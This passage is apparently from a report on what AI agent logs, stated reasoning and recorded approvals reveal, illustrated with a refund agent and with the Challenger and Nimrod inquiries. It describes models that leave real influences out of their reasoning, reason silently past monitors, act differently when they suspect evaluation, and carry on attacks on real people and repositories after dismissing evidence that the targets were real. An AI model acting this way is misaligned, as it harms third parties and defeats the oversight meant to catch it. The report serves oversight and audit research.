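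In October, METR went further in a proposal for assessing unreleased models, asking for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. With such access in July, the investigators could have written their own search for relevant transcripts instead of waiting for OpenAI's third attempt.

Companies have since offered more access, but they still largely control the terms. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems from test environments. Anthropic has promised "embedded evaluators" access like an employee's and named the consultancy Accenture as the first. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter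 that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's assessment will be narrower in scope than METR had proposed. Apollo Research, another of the four, will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to.

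## Does an agent's recorded reasoning show why it acted?

A transcript can be complete and unaltered and still give the wrong reason for an action. Suppose the refund agent returns €80 for a mug after writing that the photo shows a crack and that shop policy covers breakages. The customer had also falsely claimed that a manager had approved the refund, and the agent's text doesn't mention this. If the agent paid because of that claim, the log records the payment accurately and gives a plausible reason, but it doesn't show that customers can get money by inventing a manager's approval.

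### Reasoning, explanations and reason fields

A log may hold reasoning the model wrote before acting, an explanation it gave afterwards when asked, or an entry in a reason field that the software requires.

Stated reasoning is the record most likely to show why an agent acted, because the model produces its action with that text in its context. But the model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what steps a model took from why it gave an answer. The refund agent's text may accurately report that it compared the photo with the policy, but omit the influence that mattered.

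Training can also make the recorded reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes, including training against a monitor that reads the reasoning and accidentally letting the reasoning affect the model's grade. OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning in this way and concluded that doing so probably had no substantial effect on how much the reasoning reveals. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

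A company that buys access to a model may not get the reasoning at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked vendors' documentation in May, OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the raw text, and Anthropic omitted the text by default for some models. Another model writes the summary, and that step can also fail. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes a passage from AISI's July incident in which the summarising model apparently refused to describe the agent's plan, so the record contains the refusal instead of a summary.

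When somebody asks a model afterwards to explain what it did, the model writes new text based on the transcript, and its answer depends on how the question is put. Anthropic paused one of its transcripts at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that the operators wouldn't read the reply.

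A reason field is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for why an agent acted. If the refund tool rejects any request without a reason code, the agent will supply one, and "damaged item" will appear on both valid and invalid refunds. Counting the codes is still useful, because a sudden rise in "damaged item" is worth investigating. The log should label each kind of reason so that readers don't mistake a required code for the model's reasoning.

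### The planted-hint test

Researchers can test whether stated reasoning mentions a known influence. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, and repeated runs rule out chance, the hint caused the change. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25%.

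Miles Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. This lowered accuracy on the real questions by as much as 36%, and the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often invented a justification for the answer instead of mentioning the hint.

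These figures cover only cases where a hint changed the answer, so they don't show that most stated reasoning is false. A model can omit a hint whose influence still shows in its steps. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had failed the hint test. For some models, more than half of these explanations were faithful by at least one of the other measures.

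Newer versions of the test therefore measure whether a reader could have worked out the influence from the reasoning. In the evaluations in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a second model sees the reasoning but not the final answer, and predicts a property of the first model's behaviour. One evaluation covers stored user information that might sway the model's advice, a situation closer to an agent's work than answering an exam question.

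The shop could run its own version on 200 old refund requests, once unchanged and once with an added line saying that a manager has approved the refund. If the agent pays 120 without the line and 150 with it, the line accounts for about 30 extra refunds. Staff can then read those transcripts and count how many mention the manager. This method can only test influences that somebody already suspects.

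### Hard problems without written reasoning

A model that can work out an answer without writing out its reasoning leaves investigators less to read. AISI has been measuring this ability in models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

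AISI gave models maths problems and didn't let them write out any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study with a wider range of tasks, puts the figure between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the test tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

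A short or empty reasoning field doesn't show that an agent's decision was simple. A clerk needs perhaps two minutes to decide on a refund, so a current model could probably weigh the photo, the policy and the customer's tone without writing about any of them. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some of Astra's successful attacks in OpenAI's simulated tests contained only tool calls and no reasoning text, even at the highest reasoning settings.

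To look for the causes, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They found that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, they also point to the model's architecture, later training methods and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model that writes a lot can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to check, but the long text takes more computing power.

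How much an agent's log shows therefore depends partly on which model the organization buys. If the shop moves its refund agent to a model that writes less, refunds may get faster but the records may become less detailed, and the person who signed the risk acceptance may not hear about the loss of detail.

Newer models are also better at controlling what appears in their reasoning when instructed to, so a record with no suspicious thoughts is weaker evidence than it used to be.

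What a model writes also varies with the setting. According to Exame, a November study by OpenAI found that six models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, but in only 5% to 24% of the sessions examined from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. A risk acceptance that cites reasoning recorded during tests may therefore rely on text unlike what the agent writes in real use.

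### Replaying a case with one fact changed

Rerunning an agent from a saved point in the transcript can test its stated reason for acting, just as it could show whether a customer's message had tricked the refund agent. If the agent wrote that it acted because of some fact, and it takes the same action when that fact is changed, the action probably didn't depend on that fact.

AISI used this method on its own July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The model had often written that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that belief explained the attack, correcting it should have made the attack less likely.

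Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, built simulated copies of the evaluation. They started the model from a standard "compaction summary", a condensed account of its work so far. They repeatedly edited this summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*), but the attack rate did not fall.

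Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether going ahead would cause harm, and found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its invalid arguments all favoured continuing; according to The Indian Express, it never wrongly argued that a target was real. Honest confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

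Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same case. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models did so in 0 to 13% of runs.

Anthropic then edited the model's own notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning added before the attack began lowered the rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

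AISI's result and Anthropic's 13% may seem to conflict because the two teams changed different things. AISI described the target in a summary of the work so far, while Anthropic put a warning about harm into the model's own notes. The outcome may depend on where the text appears, how directly it concerns harm, and how far the agent has already gone. A single replay with a single edit is weak evidence about what caused an action, especially if it shows no effect.

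Another weakness of replays is that they are simulations. A model that dismisses its target as simulated during a replay is correct, regardless of what it would have done to a real person. Newer models behaved better in these tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether they did so because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

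### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic had already revised one explanation that relied on its models' stated reasoning. On 30 July it described three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation and so appeared to believe it.

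Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It concedes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

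The new explanation came mostly from replays and from questions to the models.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What the replays showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Signs of the real internet raised mentions of a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point |
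| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |

The Mythos 5 transcript records 1,881 actions, during which the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. It could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently when it came in the middle of a plan.

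Anthropic also found that one line stating unambiguously that the server was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. So the July explanation wasn't entirely wrong, because the model's beliefs about what was real did affect its actions when the evidence was clear. The September explanation fits the ambiguous cases much better.

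Part of the cause may be that the model tends to continue what it has already started. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. If the refund agent behaves similarly, an instruction at the top of a long conversation is a much weaker hazard control than the same instruction repeated before each payment.

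Anthropic also tried to check the model's internal state, using tools that translate its internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the tools' output contained a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

The research model's transcript shows how misleading one good outcome can be. In August, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* quoted a security expert who cited the model's decision to stop as an example of alignment, meaning behaviour in line with what people intended. The model did stop, but the 5.5% suggests that this was partly luck. The replays covered only ten actions, so the model might have stopped in more of them had they run longer.

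The two accounts were also based on different records. For the July account, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts and scanned about 141,000. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some runs with internet access that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about one in 52, for signs of internet access such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A scan this large makes another missed incident less likely, but the result still depends on the first filter recognising internet access and on Claude judging the flagged transcripts correctly.

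In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its assigned target, tried eight times to leave the task but couldn't, and went on to attack an outside organisation's machine. When Anthropic questioned it later, the model answered 79% of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise and 21% of the time that it was real but part of the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It never answered that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated organisation. An investigator would have learned more by counting the model's attempts to leave than from these answers alone.

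### Why the text is still worth keeping

Stated reasoning often shows intent that actions alone don't. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. A log of tool calls would show the upload but not that the model had considered this objection and dismissed it. Obsolete reports that the agent in the AISI incident eventually wrote "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine" and continued.

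Recorded reasoning also gives investigators something to test. The model had written down its belief that it was in a simulation, and without that record Anthropic could not have discovered how little the belief explained. Anthropic still trusts stated reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of more than 40 researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning is imperfect but promising, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Even after its December findings, UK AISI holds in *How AI systems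 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

But recorded reasoning can also lead a reader to overlook a bad action. In a simulated security test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. OpenAI's published account doesn't include the number of records or a reason for the difference, and related models may miss the same kinds of violations. Anthropic had a similar result with a new monitor that reads reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on the model's text, it concluded that the environment was simulated.

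A reviewer can reduce this danger by judging the actions first. For a disputed refund, the reviewer compares the payment with the cap, the order and the scope of the risk acceptance, writes down a verdict, and only then reads the agent's reasoning. If the reasoning changes the verdict, the reviewer should look for a separate record that supports it, such as the photo.

If the shop counts reading the agent's reasoning as a hazard control, the acceptance also needs a condition on whether that reasoning is available. For each refund, the log could record whether it holds the raw text, a summary or nothing. Suppose 95% of refunds had raw text when the head of customer service signed the acceptance, and a model update later lowers the share to 40%. She should then review the acceptance, even if refunds are as accurate as before, because a control she relied on is missing for most of them.

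## Does a recorded approval show that someone weighed the risk?

The refund agent needs staff approval for any refund above €100. For a €140 refund, the log might contain a staff account, the time 15:31 and the word "approved". This entry proves that somebody using that account pressed a button then, but not whether they saw the customer's photo or only a line reading "Refund €140?", whether they understood the case, or whether they could have refused without displeasing a manager who tracks the number of closed tickets.

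All three gaps occur in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

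Refusing can also be harder than it looks. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Agents are designed to try another route after a refusal, so the person may soon face a new prompt for much the same thing.

### How often people approve

Most of the usage data comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic gives no sample or period for either number, so the rise may not be real.

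Many users let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from accounts opened after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

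Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but anyone who reached 750 sessions in five months is an unusually heavy user, so the comparison may partly be between different kinds of people. Most of the common reasons for interrupting also had little to do with risk. In the largest group of interruptions, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

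By August, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Clicking "don't ask again" is in effect a small risk acceptance with no expiry date. A command that runs in August may have been approved by a click in April, when the user was working on something else.

Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.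 The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but they suggest that a team's careful code review is weak evidence that it approves actions carefully.

### Two clerks with the same approval rate

A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were safe, or that nobody was reading them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they can be critical. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

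Suppose two clerks at the shop each handle 1,000 refund requests, of which ten are unwarranted.

| | Attentive clerk | Inattentive clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwarranted requests refused, out of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests refused, out of 990 | 21 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Seeded requests refused, out of 40 | About 36 | About 4 |

The last row shows how the shop could tell the two clerks apart. A seeded request is a test request with a known fault, which the shop mixes in with the real ones after disabling the test request's payment. The fault has to be visible on the clerk's screen, such as a photo of a different product. If a clerk refuses 36 of 40 seeded requests, the 95% confidence interval for the clerk's true refusal rate is about 77% to 96%. If a clerk refuses four, it is about 4% to 23%. Forty tests are plenty to distinguish these two clerks, but not to distinguish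 a rate of 80% from one of 90%.

The shop also has to count refusals of legitimate requests, because a clerk who refused everything would get a perfect score on the seeded requests. It should label the tests in the log afterwards so that an investigator doesn't mistake them for real refunds. A company with a legal duty to provide human oversight could use the results as evidence that the oversight works.

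Anthropic ran a seeded test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

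In the published counts, auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Having the testers review what the classifier let through would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone protecting their own database might do considerably better. Anthropic was also making the case for a product change.

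### Checks that miss the fault

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions through permission prompts refused about 60% of those that went beyond the task (they approved 96 of 238), so the 13.6% isn't a general measure of how well people review agents. In the first 94 participants, rules that users had written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompts did.

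People also miss faults for reasons other than inattention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence four or five out of five.

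In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the mandatory check, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those they didn't notice it. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. An approval record that lists "tests run: 3" could describe either kind of check.

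Specialists make these mistakes too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

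*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence that people defer too readily to automated advice in nine studies and no such evidence in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the effect was much weaker in the other studies that did the same. The shop can't assume that its refund staff resemble paid testers or radiologists, so it has good reason to run its own seeded test.

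Review improved after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the rise. A visible failure also seemed to help, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so the result is only suggestive.

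Showing reviewers better evidence can also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor's court filing meets the legal requirements for winning an unanswered case. The assistant cites the evidence for each requirement. With it, reviewers' accuracy rose by 6% and their review time fell by more than 25%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions tables. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference to accuracy. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

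### When a model gives the approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decisions. In tests published in March, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The miss rate also depends on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

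OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox and asks permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent answers those requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

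This reviewer approves about 99% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do, yet it denied 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped. A reviewer can therefore approve most requests and still check them. But testers managed to mislead this one, and it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

A person still has to answer for these approvals, because a model can't. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the mode changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits. The automatic reviewer is best treated as a hazard control, so the risk acceptance belongs to whoever decided to rely on it. Its miss rate is part of the residual risk. Suppose the shop had a model approve refunds above €100, and one unwarranted request arrived each day. At a 17% miss rate, the shop would pay one roughly every six days. The head of customer service could accept that risk, provided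 the shop had measured the miss rate on its own refunds.

Often nobody makes this decision explicitly. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. A small company that never opens the settings has accepted the classifier's errors by default, even though Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The log should identify the reviewing model and its version, because readers would take an approval under the user's name to mean that a person had reviewed the action.

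In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Checking the action against the scope of a risk acceptance would avoid guessing what the user meant.

### Eight approvals and no one in charge

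Agents can also approve one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

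Teams sacrificed more sepsis detection than single agents did. With the model Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With Opus 4.7, the share was 36 points lower. For two less capable models, the gaps were only one and five points.

A project-manager agent had split the work among eight coders, each responsible for one module. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often, a pattern known as diffusion of responsibility. Statistically adjusting for the three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4, which fits the explanation well but doesn't prove it.

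In some versions, a coder couldn't finish a module until a reviewer had approved it. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, and they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, but none of these reliably closed the gap. A log from such a team could contain an approval for all eight modules even though nobody had checked how many sepsis patients the finished program would miss.

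The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. With this change, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. It worked less consistently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind single agents. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well on that task. The study covers only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

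An approval in the audit trail should specify whether the approver was responsible for one module or the whole result. Naming an agent as safety lead doesn't transfer the risk acceptance to it.

### What an approval record could hold

For the €140 refund, a more informative record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | This refund only | Software |
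| Material displayed | Photo, order history and amount, with a hash of the screen | Software |
| Time spent | 48 seconds, on the clerk's 12th request of the shift | Software |
| Alternatives offered | Approve, refuse, ask the customer for more, pass to a supervisor | Software |
| Reason | "Crack runs through the handle, one mug on the order, no earlier refund" | Clerk |

What the reviewer saw matters because the same request can be displayed in very different ways. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four displays in a study with 80 reviewers and 960 decisions. The simplest display leaves out the details of the action, while the fullest links the action to earlier steps and shows their combined consequence. An ordinary log would record an approval the same way for both displays.

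The time someone spends before approving is better evidence that they didn't review a request than that they did. A three-second approval of a long contract, for example, shows that nobody read it first. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But Beck and colleagues' participants averaged 55 seconds on each table whether their answer was right or wrong. It is also worth recording how many requests the clerk had already handled, because Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts.

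The responses available to the clerk show whether there was a practical way to express doubt without refusing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats the available responses as one of six features of an approval system. Some products offer a warning or a further check between allowing and denying. If the clerk could only approve or refuse, an approval may just mean that refusing seemed too harsh.

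*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document why they agreed as well as why they disagreed. It also suggests that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, and that someone audit a sample of agreements.

One objection is that people will fill in each new field by routine, and *Bias in the Loop* partly supports it. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through than participants without this requirement, but their overall accuracy didn't fall because they also changed fewer correct figures. If the shop asked clerks for a reason only when they refused a refund, approving would be easier than refusing. If it asked for a reason every time, clerks would probably enter a stock answer such as "checked, looks fine"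 hundreds of times.

Software can fill in the first four fields automatically, so the objection applies mainly to the reason. The shop could ask for a reason only on refund requests above €500, whether the clerk approves or refuses them, and include a few seeded requests among them. If a clerk approves a seeded request with the reason "photo matches order" when the photo shows a different product, the shop knows that the clerk didn't base the reason on the photo. The risk acceptance can then set a condition on the results, for example that staff refuse at least 30 of every 40 seeded requests.

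## How do documented safety decisions differ from the ones organisations make?

A logged approval can leave out how little the approver looked at. Organisations leave similar gaps in their records of larger decisions, such as keeping an aircraft in service or restarting a test. Inquiries have sometimes compared these records with what people did.

There are four kinds of gap between documented safety decisions and the ones organisations make. The organisation may have no record of the decision. The record may be outdated because the system has changed since somebody signed off. It may be accurate but unused because the people who needed it never saw it. Or somebody may have written it to justify a decision already made.

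### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

NASA had documented this hazard. It classed a part as "Criticality 1" if the part had no backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident explained that NASA could use such a part only with a waiver.

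In 1985, a joint from an earlier flight turned out to have an eroded secondary O-ring, which meant that the primary one had failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until somebody resolves or waives the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Presidential Commission, Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA, and two other senior officials knew nothing of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness to fly.

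The waivers existed, but they didn't reach the people deciding whether to launch. The Presidential Commission found that NASA's management briefings had also played down the joint problem. One remedy would be to count renewals. If the head of customer service renews the refund agent's risk acceptance a third time without fixing anything, the next renewal could require the finance director's signature.

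For her 1996 book on the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for broken rules as evidence of misconduct and picked the three most controversial cases. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says the apparent violations turned out to be "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". Her explanation is the "normalisation of deviance", in which each flight that returned safely with some erosion made that amount look acceptable and became the starting point for the next decision.

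If Vaughan is right that managers followed the rules, stricter enforcement would have produced much the same set of signed waivers. The Commission's finding about the senior officials holds whether or not she is right. Vaughan's account suggests a further safeguard: comparing each renewal with the original requirement instead of with the previous renewal. Otherwise, the shop's refund cap could rise from €100 to €120, then €150, then €200, and every step would look small.

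### A safety case for an aircraft already in service

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was finished 18 months before the fire and missed the key dangers. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

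The Nimrod inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes how this assumption turned the safety case into a "tick box" exercise. The Royal Air Force was already flying the aircraft, and the people preparing the safety case treated their task as documenting that it was safe rather than finding out whether it was.

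A long record without an accident is evidence of safety, but the fleet's record was weaker evidence than people assumed. In 1969, 1979 and 1989, designers introduced the flaws that led to the fire, so for much of those 30 years the fleet lacked at least one of them. The refund agent's record has the same weakness if somebody adds a tool halfway through the year.

Counting the unresolved hazards would have exposed part of the problem. According to the inquiry, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it presented its work as complete. A program can find such entries in a hazard log, but it can't show whether the people writing the safety case would accept an unwelcome answer. To check that, the organisation can ask them at the start which finding would ground the aircraft. If they can't name one, the safety case is unlikely to affect the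 decision.

### A judgement that outlasted the models it was made for

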